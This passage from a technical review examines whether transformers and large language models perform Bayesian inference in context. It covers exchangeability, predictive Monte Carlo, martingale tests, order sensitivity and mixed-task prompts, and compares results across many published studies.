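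In this formula, the weights of the two predictors depend on training, not on the prompt. A fully Bayesian mixture would shift towards the generalising predictor whenever a prompt came from a task unlike any in training, because the memorising predictor would fit that prompt badly. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula only to sequences from the training tasks and left unfamiliar tasks to later work. Their results therefore show that a network can combine two strategies, but not that it chooses between them by Bayes' rule while processing a prompt.

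### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

All these comparisons concern predictions. To recover the posterior itself from a network's output, researchers use a theorem about sequences whose order doesn't matter.

A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its items never changes its probability. Suppose a program predicts that, after h heads in n coin tosses, the next toss will be heads with probability (h + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of two heads and then a tail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12. The probability of a head, then a tail, then a head is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. The program gives the same probability to every reordering of a sequence, whatever its length.

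De Finetti's theorem states that every infinite exchangeable sequence can be generated by drawing a hidden distribution at random once, then drawing each item independently from it. For the rule above, the hidden distribution is a coin flip whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The program only counts heads, but it behaves as if it held a prior over biases and updated it by Bayes' rule.

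The hidden distribution can also be recovered by having the program generate long sequences. If it draws each toss from its own prediction and adds the result to the sequence, the share of heads settles to a fixed value in every run, but that value differs between runs. Over many runs, the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and this even distribution is the prior.

Order matters in a Markov chain, where each state depends on the one before. A related theorem by Diaconis and Freedman covers sequences whose probability depends only on the first state and how many times each transition between states occurs. If every state keeps recurring, such a sequence is a mixture of Markov chains, and long continuations reveal the transition table.

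### Reading the posterior from long continuations

Predictive Monte Carlo, which Aswadi and colleagues apply to transformers, uses these theorems as a measuring method. It has four steps:

1. Give the network a prompt, or an empty one to measure its prior.
2. Sample the next item from the network's prediction, add it to the sequence, and repeat until the sequence is long. For regression, draw each new input at random and let the network supply the output.
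3. Estimate the task from the completed sequence. The estimate is the share of each outcome for urns, a least-squares fit for regression, and a table of transition frequencies for Markov chains.
4. Repeat many times from the same prompt. The spread of the estimates is the posterior.

The coin experiment described earlier, which recovered a Beta(6, 28) curve, is the simplest case. Finite continuations add some spread to the estimates. With the 450 tosses generated in that experiment, even a network certain of a bias of 0.176 would give estimates with a standard deviation of about 0.017, which is small compared with the true posterior's 0.064. In the regression experiments, which used 56 generated pairs after a prompt of eight, the extra spread is about 0.07 per coefficient. The method therefore can't distinguish a posterior concentrated on a single task from one spread over a very narrow range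 of tasks.

Comparing point predictions can miss much larger differences between posteriors. Aswadi and colleagues give an example with two coefficients and one observation, where the input (1, 1) gave the output 1. A bell-curve prior and a prior that favours coefficients of exactly zero both lead to posteriors with a mean of (0.5, 0.5), so they make the same point prediction for every new input. But for the input (1, −1), the first prior leads to a predicted distribution of outputs with a single peak at zero, while the second leads to one with two separate peaks.

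Comparing whole distributions for the next item doesn't always distinguish posteriors either. A network whose posterior is entirely on a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, and so does one whose posterior is split evenly between biases of 0.2 and 0.8. Their predictions differ only over more than one toss, where the first gives two heads a probability of 0.25 and the second gives 0.34. If a network's predictions matched a reference after every possible sequence, the posteriors would have to match too, but experiments test a limited number of prompts.

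### Results for urns, regression and Markov chains

Aswadi and colleagues trained transformers with about 100,000 parameters on urns with 12 kinds of ball and on Markov chains with 10 states. For regression with eight coefficients, they used transformers with about 3.5 million parameters. The table shows which reference posterior the measured posterior matched when there were few training tasks.

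| Task family | Training tasks | Prompt length | Prompt from a training task | Prompt from a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urns | 8 | 16 balls | Memorising | Memorising |
| Regression | 8 | 8 examples | Memorising | Neither |
| Markov chains | 4 | 8 states | Memorising, loosely | Memorising, loosely |

In all three families, the measured prior also matched the training tasks. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a transformer can behave as if it had settled on one item from its training data. With urns, for example, two randomly chosen tasks differ by an average of 0.92 nats per ball. Sixteen balls therefore give about 15 nats of evidence against a typical rival task, far more than the 2.1 nats needed to overcome a uniform prior over eight urns.

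The network also matched the memorising posterior on urns that were not in its training set. That posterior gives no probability to a new urn, so it divides its weight among the eight known urns according to how well each fits the data. A generalising posterior would have allowed for an urn not seen in training. For these urns, then, misspecification has the effect that the theory predicts, and the network still makes its predictions as if each new urn were one of the eight it was trained on.

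The results on unfamiliar regression prompts are harder to interpret, because the estimates matched neither the memorising posterior nor the generalising one. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may follow some third rule on such prompts, or the method may be invalid there, because a trained network only approximates the exchangeable sequences it learned from. If its continuations drift as they get longer, their spread is no longer a posterior. Several conditions weaker than exchangeability would also make the method valid. One is the martingale property, which requires that a model's beliefs don't shift on average when it conditions on its own samples. Nobody has a practical way to check these conditions on a trained network, so the researchers can't say which explanation is right.

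The looser match for Markov chains has more ordinary causes. The network has to track a transition table with 90 free numbers, but it is no larger than the network for urns, which has to track only 11. The reference posteriors also left out the information that the first state gives about the table, and this omission matters when the prompt has only eight states.

With more training tasks, the measured posteriors moved from memorising to generalising in all three families. Transient generalisation also appeared, at 32 tasks for urns and regression and at 8 for Markov chains. For urns, the change with more tasks was visible in the posterior but not in the predictions for the same 16-ball prompts.

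### Beliefs inside the network

Another way to look for a posterior is to search the network's internal activations. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. A linear probe is a regression that predicts some quantity from this vector. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) reports that in 2024 Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models and showed that the residual stream linearly encodes a belief state. A probe recovered the exact posterior over the current hidden state at each token.

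Those sequences looked nothing like language, so Jerpelea had the language model Gemma 2 2B write ordinary text while a program pushed its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the latent variable. From one token to the next, it had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on 400,000 of these documents, giving it no information about the directions.

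An ideal observer who knows the ring and the teacher model's probabilities can calculate the exact posterior over the eight directions. The most probable direction under this posterior was correct for 76.2% of tokens. Because an exact posterior is calibrated, that direction must have had an average probability of about 0.76, so the posterior was often far from concentrated on one direction. Each token provided about 0.05 to 0.1 nats of evidence. The roughly 20 tokens before each change therefore provided 1 to 2 nats, less than the ln 8 = 2.1 nats needed to overcome a uniform prior over eight options.

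A probe of the trained network explained 49% of the variance in the exact posterior and picked the right direction for 57.7% of tokens, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Part of this success doesn't depend on learning the ring, because a second network, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven at random, reached 41% and 52% on the same documents. The two networks were indistinguishable before the first change of direction in each document, when having learned the ring doesn't help. This supports the idea that the first network's small advantage comes from updating its estimate of the posterior with the right transition rule. But the probe left about half the variance unexplained, either because the network's estimate was inexact or because it stored the estimate in a form that a linear probe can't read.

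*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) combines tests of behaviour with an analysis of the network's parts. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) summarise its main results in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*. In one task, the network had to infer a random one-to-one mapping between two sets of symbols from examples. With ten symbols there are 3.6 million mappings, too many to memorise, and each example rules out those that disagree with it. After seven examples, six mappings remain and the next answer has three equally likely values, or 1.58 bits of entropy. On average, the entropy of the transformers' predictions was within 0.1 bits of the correct value. The transformers also tracked the posterior in a five-state hidden Markov model to within 0.05 bits of KL divergence. Removing any one layer increased the error more than tenfold. The entropy comparison is incomplete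 evidence for the mapping task, because a network that spread its probability evenly over three wrong answers would also score 1.58 bits.

Agarwal and colleagues then looked for the same internal patterns in six families of larger models, including Pythia, Llama 3 and Mistral. In the small networks, vectors in the last attention layer lay along an axis ordered by the entropy of the next-token prediction. The larger models showed a similar axis, most clearly when all the prompts came from one domain, such as mathematics. The researchers also tested prompts with up to eight words labelled as positive or negative, and found that positions along the axis correlated with the entropy that Bayes' rule would give.

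These patterns don't show that the larger models infer concepts by Bayes' rule, and Agarwal and colleagues don't claim that they do. The axis tracks uncertainty about the next token, which can be high even when the concept is certain, as with rolls of a fair die. When the researchers removed the axis in Pythia 410M, they destroyed the pattern but did not do comparable damage to the model's Bayesian-like behaviour. They conclude that uncertainty can be read from the axis, but that the computation is spread more widely.

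### In-context reinforcement learning

The same questions arise when a transformer has to act. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several options, called arms, and each arm gives a reward drawn from its own unknown distribution. An in-context reinforcement learner is a transformer that chooses its next arm based on the past choices and rewards in its prompt. In theory, one type, the Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), does posterior sampling if it is perfectly trained, meaning that it chooses each arm with the posterior probability that this arm is the best. Thompson sampling is the standard algorithm that does this exactly.

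Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, tested two conditions that any posterior sampler must meet. The first is that its choice probabilities should depend only on the sufficient statistics, which in the simplest bandits are how many times the agent has tried each arm and the total reward from that arm. They sorted 5,000 records by reward, or replaced each arm's individual rewards with different ones that had the same average, and checked whether the choice probabilities changed. The second condition is the martingale property.

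DPT failed every test of the first condition, sufficient statistics, with p-values of 0.0002 or less. The martingale test requires reward predictions, which DPT doesn't make, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that do, DPT′ and GDPT. Both also failed every test of sufficient statistics. DPT′ failed every martingale test, and GDPT failed all but two, which had p-values of 0.099 and 0.094. Redesigning DPT and DPT′ to ignore the order of the record removed the effect of sorting, but both still failed when the rewards changed, and DPT′ still failed the martingale tests.

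DPT′ is poor evidence on the second condition, because even a perfect version could fail it. DPT′ learns to predict the best arm and a reward from that arm, and the test adds these pairs to its record as if they were ordinary observations. Suppose arm A gives a reward half the time, and arm B is equally likely to be a version that gives one 90% of the time or a version that gives one 10% of the time. The probability that B is best is then 0.5. Whenever DPT′ predicts that B is best, it draws the reward from the 90% version. A network that treats this as a normal trial of B will, on average, raise its probability that B is best from 0.5 to 0.66 after one step. GDPT learns to predict the next choice and reward in a real record, so this problem can't explain its failures.

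The sorted records have a different weakness. Rewards in strictly ascending order hardly ever occur in training, so mistakes on them add almost nothing to the training loss. A network could therefore be close to Bayesian on ordinary records and still fail on sorted ones. Few-shot prompts pose the same problem for language models.

The p-values also depend on sample size, and with 5,000 samples even a small deviation can be very easy to detect. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, GDPT performed almost as well as Thompson sampling, although its choice probabilities on prepared records were still measurably different. Good performance therefore doesn't prove that an agent samples from a posterior.

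## Whether uncertainty shrinks as it should in large language models

Researchers can calculate the correct posterior for a small transformer trained on known tasks, but not for a large language model. They can still test a large model for properties shared by all Bayesian learners that treat their data as exchangeable, whatever their priors. Such a learner's forecasts should not drift when it continues a prompt with its own samples. Under broad conditions, its uncertainty about a fixed source should also shrink at a known rate as the prompt grows, and checking for this tests concentration directly.

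### The martingale property

Suppose that a prompt lists n items. A model has the martingale property if, given only the prompt, it expects the same distribution at every later position:

p(item n+1 = z | prompt) = p(item n+k = z | prompt), for every k and z.

The forecast on the right averages over everything the model might generate in between.

A Bayesian learner on exchangeable data must make the same forecast for item n+1 as for item n+k, because swapping the two items leaves the probability of every sequence unchanged. De Finetti's theorem leads to the same conclusion, since the learner's forecast for any position is Σ p(z | c) · p(c | prompt), which does not depend on the position.

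Suppose a learner starts with a flat prior over a coin's bias and sees 7 heads in 10 tosses. It then predicts heads with probability 8/12. If it samples the next toss from this prediction and adds the result to the record, the probability rises to 9/13 after a head and falls to 8/13 after a tail. The average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 8/12 × 9/13 + 4/12 × 8/13 = 8/12, so the average change is zero.

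Any model that generates text one token at a time defines a single joint distribution, so its forecast for toss 60 is always the average of the forecasts it might make after toss 59. A model fails the test when its forecasts for toss 51 and toss 60 differ, which means it treats position as informative. A Bayesian learner that expected the coin to change could do the same, so the test needs data that the model has reason to treat as exchangeable.

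Falck and colleagues illustrate the practical problem with a trial of a headache drug. A company has results from 50 of 100 patients and asks a model to simulate the other 50. If the model's forecasts drift as it adds simulated patients, the predicted outcome of the trial depends on the order in which it simulates them.

### Coherence and sharpness

The martingale property is a condition of coherence and does not measure sharpness. Before the first toss, a learner with a flat prior over a coin's bias is as unsure as it can be about the coin, yet it meets the condition exactly. Suppose a program gives heads a probability of 0.50 on the first toss and adds 0.01 on each later toss until it reaches 0.90, whatever the results. The program has no uncertainty about the long run, because its forecasts imply that the share of heads always settles at 0.90. But it fails the condition because its forecasts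 for the first toss and the fortieth differ.

The two are still connected in practice, because predictive Monte Carlo, which measures a posterior from the spread of long continuations, is valid only if the continuations don't drift.

### Falck, Wang and Holmes's test for drift

Falck and colleagues were the first to test the property directly on large models. They used Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B, GPT-3 with 2.7 and 170 billion parameters, GPT-3.5 and, in a few experiments, GPT-4, all of which are now old.

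The experiments used three kinds of synthetic data. The first was tosses of coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. The second was measurements drawn from normal distributions with a variance of 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third imitated clinical records, in which patients with a fever had a 70% chance of an invented disease and the others had a 30% chance. The coin and measurement prompts contained 20, 50 or 100 items and stated that the items were independent and identically distributed. A model generated 200 continuations of each prompt, either half or twice as long as the list of items.

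The first statistic is the average of the first half of the continuations minus the average of the second half. For measurements, the researchers also applied it to the squared values. The second statistic measures whether each generated item is related more closely to the next item than to one several places later. Both should be near zero. The researchers computed them for a Bayesian model with a weak prior to find out how much they vary by chance.

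With coin tosses, most models stayed within the expected range when continuations were short, though GPT-4 did not for the coins with a 30% or 50% chance of heads. Failures became more common when continuations were twice as long as the prompt. When Llama 2 and Mistral continued 100 tosses for another 1,000, the drift was even worse, and the share of heads rose steadily.

Failures over long continuations are weak evidence about how a model treats its prompt, because small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance per item of departing from the task, it has a 22% chance of doing so within 25 items and a 63% chance within 100. Falck and colleagues favoured short continuations and removed outliers for this reason.

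The results for measurements are harder to explain away. With 100 measurements around −1 and continuations of only 50 values, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly drifted. GPT-3.5's values instead varied too little, with a variance of 0.71. A Bayesian model that knows the variance is 1 must predict values with a variance above 1, because its uncertainty about the mean adds to the variance. On the clinical records, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both departed from the reference model.

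Fine-tuning the smaller GPT-3 on similar data reduced its violations, but it still failed some checks. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models in the study, generally did worst. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have made in-context learning less Bayesian, though the evidence is slight with so few models.

### How fast the spread narrowed

The third statistic tests concentration. Falck and colleagues estimated the coin's bias from the share of heads in each continuation, then measured the interquartile range of these estimates, which is the width of the middle half. They used only the fair coin and short continuations, because all the models roughly satisfied the martingale property there. For a Bayesian model, the spread should fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses in the prompt.

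GPT-3.5's spread was too small when the prompt had few tosses, so it was overconfident. As the prompts grew, the spreads of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B narrowed more slowly than the Bayesian model's. Mistral 7B and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate but didn't match it exactly. GPT-3's difference from that rate was clearer when individual runs were compared.

Falck and colleagues also plotted the curves for two fractional posteriors, which discount the evidence. With a fixed discount, uncertainty still shrinks at the square-root rate, so this can't explain why it would shrink more slowly, though a discount that grew with the length of the prompt could.

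GPT-3.5's distribution was too narrow after few tosses and too wide after many, which an unusual prior doesn't explain either. A Beta(100, 100) prior, which strongly favours a fair coin, would make the posterior narrower in both cases. The posterior's standard deviation would be 0.034 after 20 evenly split tosses, against 0.104 under a flat prior, and 0.029 after 100, against 0.049.

The statistic detects slow narrowing better than it confirms correct narrowing. Each continuation is short, so the share of heads varies between continuations by chance alone. For prompts in which half the tosses are heads, the table compares an ideal Bayesian model with one that is already certain that the coin is fair. All spreads are standard deviations.

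| Tosses in the prompt | Tosses generated | Ideal posterior | Shares of heads, ideal model | Shares of heads, certain model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0.104 | 0.187 | 0.158 |
| 50 | 25 | 0.069 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.049 | 0.086 | 0.071 |

The certain model's spread is only 15 to 18% below the ideal, and it falls at almost the same rate, because the continuations get longer as the prompt does. A model could therefore show the right rate without learning anything from the prompt. A spread that is too large or falls too slowly is more informative, so the firmest finding is that the spread falls too slowly in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, although this concerns only two models and one coin.

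### The cost of sensitivity to order

When data are exchangeable, a Bayesian learner's predictions should not depend on the order of the examples, but large models' predictions often do. Falck and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that reordering the examples in a prompt could lower a model's accuracy at classifying text from near the best known to chance.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that such failures rule out exact Bayesian inference. They argue that the more useful question is how much the failures cost. Their measure is log loss, the same quantity that training minimises. Compared with an ideal Bayesian predictor, the expected extra loss on each item equals the KL divergence from the ideal prediction to the model's. Chlon and colleagues split this extra loss into two parts:

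average extra loss of one ordering = extra loss of the averaged prediction + cost of using one ordering.

Suppose the ideal probability of heads is 0.7, and a model gives 0.6 for one order of the examples and 0.8 for another. The average of the two predictions is 0.7, so its extra loss is zero, but the extra loss for a single ordering is still 0.036 bits on average. In this sense, a model can be Bayesian "in expectation" over orderings without being Bayesian for a given ordering.

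The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 observations from a source with two outcomes, such as a coin, the extra loss from a single ordering of the observations was 0.020 bits for the smaller model and 0.011 for the larger. For a source with four outcomes, it was 0.039 and 0.022 bits. Averaging over orderings brought the predictions closer to the ideal. For the smaller model and the source with four outcomes, the remaining divergence fell from 0.116 bits after 4 observations to 0.050 after 16, 0.015 after 64 and 0.005 after 256.

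A model could also predict well after 256 observations by copying the frequencies it had seen, without any Bayesian inference. Chlon and colleagues therefore compared the models with a predictor that does this. After 4 observations of the four-way source, the smaller model was 0.76 bits closer to the Bayesian prediction than the copying predictor was, mainly because it kept some probability for outcomes it had not yet seen. After 256 observations the difference was 0.001 bits, so nearly all the evidence that the model does more than copy frequencies comes from prompts with few observations.

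The effect of order varies between tasks. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions, the smaller model's probability for the correct answer had a standard deviation of 0.016 across orders of the examples. Averaging over 16 orders lowered the loss slightly but had no clear effect on accuracy. When the prompt contained retrieved passages as evidence for a factual answer, averaging over orders lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.010 for Llama 3.1 8B.

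Much of the sensitivity to order comes from the way transformers encode position. When Chlon and colleagues restarted the position numbers at the beginning of every example, the variance due to order fell by a factor of 21, while the loss rose by 0.02 nats. But in a task where the first example had a special meaning, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66 nats.

These experiments mostly measure predictions rather than the width of a posterior. The closest test of width uses linear regression. A Bayesian model is less certain about inputs far from those it has seen, while a single best-fitting line ignores this extra uncertainty. On prompts with 4 to 20 examples, the variance of Qwen2.5's predictions correlated with the Bayesian variance, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.83. This suggests that the model keeps some uncertainty about the underlying line, but it doesn't show that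 this uncertainty shrinks at the right rate. Low loss on coin tosses doesn't show this either, because predictions of the next toss don't reveal how wide the posterior is.

### Beliefs that drift and then stabilise

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the martingale property on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They instructed a model to answer the same question many times, one letter per line, so that each answer became part of the context for the next. Because each question had only a few possible answers, they could read the model's exact probability for each one at every step.

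On a question about common sense, Llama 3.1 8B's average probabilities drifted for about the first five answers and then levelled off. When the researchers seeded the prompt with five answers drawn independently from the model's usual responses, most of the early drift disappeared. Fine-tuning the model to match its own later predictions reduced the drift further. Seeding and fine-tuning had similar effects on OLMo 3 7B.

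This pattern looks like the reverse of the earlier coin results, where short continuations passed and long ones failed, but the prompts differ. A coin prompt contains at least 20 observations, while an unseeded question contains no answers. Kim and colleagues suggest that the model infers from the first few answers how varied the list is meant to be.

They point out that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient. A stable average can also hide large changes within each run. For example, a model might first answer A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, then repeat its first answer forever. Its average probabilities stay at 0.6 and 0.4, and it satisfies the martingale property exactly. But in each run it becomes certain after one answer, without having learned anything new about the question.

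Stability also doesn't show that the answer is right, or even that the model would normally give it. On the common-sense questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 78% of the time when asked directly. The answers it favoured over a long series were right only 50% of the time without seeds, and 78% of the time with five seeds. The unseeded results are hard to reconcile with Kim and colleagues' description of the stable state as the model's true belief.

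The experiment measures a model's predictions about answers and tests whether they are coherent, but it doesn't give the model more evidence. The spread of the long-run frequencies across runs would show how sharp the implied posterior is, but the accuracy and calibration results use only the average of those frequencies.

### Evidence that fades

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, read the probability of heads directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Every model favoured heads before it saw any tosses. When told that a coin was biased, models without instruction tuning changed little and usually still gave heads a probability of 60 to 80%. Example tosses worked better. Three clearly reduced the error, although even 100 did not remove it completely.

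Gupta and colleagues gave the models 50 coin tosses with a 75% chance of heads, followed by 50 with a 25% chance. The models' predictions broadly followed a Bayesian calculation but adapted faster after the change. A version of the calculation that gives older tosses less weight fitted better. It multiplies the old counts of heads and tails by a factor γ before adding each new toss. Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian updating, while lower values keep the total count from exceeding about 1/(1 − γ), apart from what remains of the prior.

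The fitted γ was 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B, which limits its memory to the equivalent of about eight tosses. It was 0.47 for the instruction-tuned version, or about two tosses. Across all eight models, the limit ranged from 1.4 to 11 tosses. Gupta and colleagues say that instruction tuning generally lowers γ, but it did so in only two of the three pairs they list. In the third, Mistral 7B, γ rose from 0.69 to 0.91.

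Forgetting of this kind would keep uncertainty from shrinking, and tests for drift would not detect it. If the probability of heads is p and the counts add up to S, the expected probability after the next sampled toss is (γpS + p)/(γS + 1), which equals p, so the rule has the martingale property. But each new toss moves the prediction by the same fraction of the gap between the prediction and the outcome, so a long continuation settles only when it becomes all heads or all tails. The implied posterior is therefore split between those two extremes, however long the prompt is. Forgetting could explain slow narrowing like that of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, though nobody has fitted γ to those models.

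The values may also exaggerate forgetting. The coin changed halfway through, and a Bayesian learner that allowed for such changes would discount old tosses too. The study takes only point estimates from each model, so it supports the claim that the models' predictions are broadly Bayesian but doesn't measure the width of a posterior.

Sarfati and colleagues found similarly fast adaptation in Llama 3.2 1B. They gave it 1,000 numbers from a bell curve centred on 300, then switched the centre to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100. The centre of the model's predictions moved quickly to 700, while their spread widened at first and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. By contrast, an ideal observer that assumed a single unchanging bell curve would still predict a mean of 392 and a standard deviation of 196 after 300 numbers from the new source.

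When the source switched back and forth every 1,000 numbers, the model adapted faster at later switches. A Bayesian learner would do the same if its concepts included alternating sources. The comparison therefore rules out one simple Bayesian model but not more flexible ones.

Sarfati and colleagues call what they track a posterior over the mean and standard deviation. They read it from the distribution for the next number and from internal activations that mirror that distribution. A wide prediction just after the switch could reflect either uncertainty about which source is active or confidence in a single source with a wide spread, and we can't tell which from the output alone.

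### Learning curves and word frequencies

Another approach is to infer the posterior from a learning curve. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derive a formula for how the probability of the correct answer rises with the number of examples, n. In its simplest form there is one right task and one alternative:

p = [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ · P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ · P₋^(Kn)].

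The symbols ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the priors of the two tasks, and P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities of a correct example under each task. K measures how much evidence one example provides. The formula is the posterior predictive distribution when every example is identical.

Suppose the right task has a prior of 0.001 and K is 1. The right task gives correct examples a probability of 0.8, and the alternative gives them 0.2. The predicted probability of a correct example is then 20% with no examples, 24% after three, 50% after five and 79% after eight. It rises because the posterior shifts to the right task. If K were 0.5, the same change would take twice as many examples.

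Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian formula to transformers trained on GINC, the synthetic dataset of Xie and colleagues. On complete curves, it did about as well as a power law and slightly worse than a logistic function. When they fitted each formula to only the first 5% of a curve and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula had the lowest error (0.049, against 0.062 for the next best). The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, which matches the five equally common concepts in the data. K generally rose with the length of the examples.

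The agreement with the known priors is encouraging, but the method can't test whether the posterior concentrates, because the formula already assumes that it does. The method fits the formula to the model's probabilities for correct answers and infers the posterior from that fit. Arora and colleagues also fitted the formula to language models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, for which there are no known priors to compare against.

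The word "prior" can also refer to something much simpler than a distribution over concepts. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, studied how far models fall back on the overall frequency of each token in training text. They found one direction in the final layer's weights that encodes these frequencies, in models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families. This let them write a model's prediction for a token w as

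p(w | context) ∝ frequency(w)^λ × context term(w).

The exponent λ measures how much the prediction relies on token frequency. It fell as a coherent passage continued, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage's tokens. When they joined two unrelated articles, λ rose sharply where the second article began and then fell again. λ was generally lower in larger models, and in Llama 3.1 70B it became negative, so higher frequency lowered a token's predicted probability.

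These changes show that models rely less on a default guess as the context becomes informative. The algebra allows any output to be divided into a prior and a context term, so the changes are not evidence that this division reflects Bayesian inference. The prior here is over tokens, so a low λ doesn't show that a model has settled on a concept.

### Learning what a user wants

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a posterior over a latent concept. A simulated user chooses one of three flights in each of five rounds, and the model has to recommend the flight the user will choose. The concept is the user's preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. There are 624 possible sets of preferences, few enough for exact Bayesian inference.

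An ideal Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, even though five rounds usually don't give it enough information to identify the user. Five choices among three flights convey at most 7.9 bits, and identifying one of 624 equally likely users takes 9.3 bits, so on average at least 1.4 bits of uncertainty remain. The assistant therefore does well without its posterior fully concentrating on one user.

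Most of the language models hardly improved after the first round. Gemma 2 9B stayed at 37%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, and Llama 3 8B rose from 36% to 38%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning or extending the interaction to 30 rounds helped little. GPT-4.1 Mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro also finished well below the ideal assistant.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models to imitate the ideal assistant's recommendations, including its early mistakes. After five rounds, Gemma reached 76%, Llama 75% and Qwen2.5 7B 68%. Training on the correct choices instead gave 61%, 62% and 53%. The improvement carried over to hotels and online shopping, which were absent from the fine-tuning data. These networks could therefore learn to update better on this kind of evidence, but their ordinary training hadn't taught them to do it reliably.

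Recommendations are predictions, and a model could get them wrong because it can't turn a correct belief into a choice. To test this, Qiu and colleagues also had the user ask the model to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly the user cares about features such as price. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the models' own, so the models failed partly because they didn't make full use of their beliefs. Fine-tuning improved the ratings as well. The ratings concern the latent variable directly, but the test measures only their accuracy, not how concentrated the model's belief is.

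The newest commercial models are harder to test than open ones. Gupta and colleagues needed token probabilities, which were unavailable for closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Falck and colleagues used only samples, but they still had to call GPT-4 separately for every generated item, because its chat interface marked which text came from the user and which from the model.

Stated probabilities avoid this problem. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) asks models for probabilities on forecasting questions from a June 2026 collection and checks them for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone who accepts them at the stated odds. For example, if a model gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.5, someone betting at those odds would pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which will pay $1. The paper runs this check before comparing models with an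 ideal Bayesian, because incoherent probabilities can't be a posterior. The check tests only coherence, so a model could pass by giving every event a probability of one half.

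## Prompts that fit several tasks, and commitment through sampling

The coin tosses and quiz questions in these tests each came from a single source or task. A prompt can also mix examples of several tasks, so that no single task explains the whole prompt. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B on such prompts, using four sets of tasks and 100 prompts per set. Each prompt had 20 examples of every task in its set, in random order, followed by a new input.

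| Input | Tasks mixed in the prompt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two numbers to add | Give the sum in digits, English, French or Spanish | Llama favoured digits, Qwen favoured English, and GPT-3.5 had no strong preference |
| A country | Give its capital, its continent or its name in capital letters | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| Two numbers joined by "@" | Copy the first, copy the second or add them | Nearly all the probability went to the three correct answers |
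| A word | Give its first or last letter, in lower or upper case | All three models gave the last-letter answers almost no probability |

In every set, each model gave a non-negligible median probability to the answers of at least two tasks. For one prompt ending in 91 + 83, the probabilities of the four correct answers were 0.52, 0.13, 0.11 and 0.22. Each would have been 0.25 if the model had followed the proportions in the prompt.

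An answer can have a low probability even when its task has a high weight, because the model may be bad at the task. In the letter set, half of the examples showed a last-letter task, and the models gave considerable probability to answers that were wrong for every task. They may have been unable to find the last letter of a word.

### Torn between tasks, or sure of a mixture

These results are evidence against concentration only if each concept is a single task. A model could instead be confident in one composite concept, such as "a list that mixes these four tasks equally". Confidence in that concept and uncertainty among single-task concepts would both split the probability of the next answer between tasks.

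When a prompt mixes examples of two tasks, an ideal Bayesian would usually prefer a composite concept, which picks one of the tasks at random for each example, to either task alone. Suppose each task gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other task's answer 0.01. A prompt with 20 examples of each then has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁴¹ under either task alone. The composite gives every answer a probability of 0.5, or about 9 × 10⁻¹³ for the whole prompt. This is about 10²⁸ times higher, so the composite's prior would have to be lower by a similar factor for a single task to be about as probable.

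Varying the proportions of the two tasks can separate the explanations. With 21 examples of one task and 19 of the other, the odds between the two single tasks are 99², or about 9,800 to one. If the model were choosing between single tasks, changing one example in an evenly split prompt would therefore move the probability of the majority task from 0.50 to nearly 1. A composite concept with adjustable proportions predicts a move to only about 0.525.

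Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch on eight tasks, each of which was to copy one particular character from a string of eight. Every training prompt contained only one task. When they mixed examples of two tasks in a prompt and varied the proportions, the network's output probabilities followed those proportions, splitting about 50:50 when the numbers were equal. They found similar behaviour in a network trained to add a fixed number from 0 to 9. A posterior over single tasks would not change so gradually unless the network heavily discounted the evidence.

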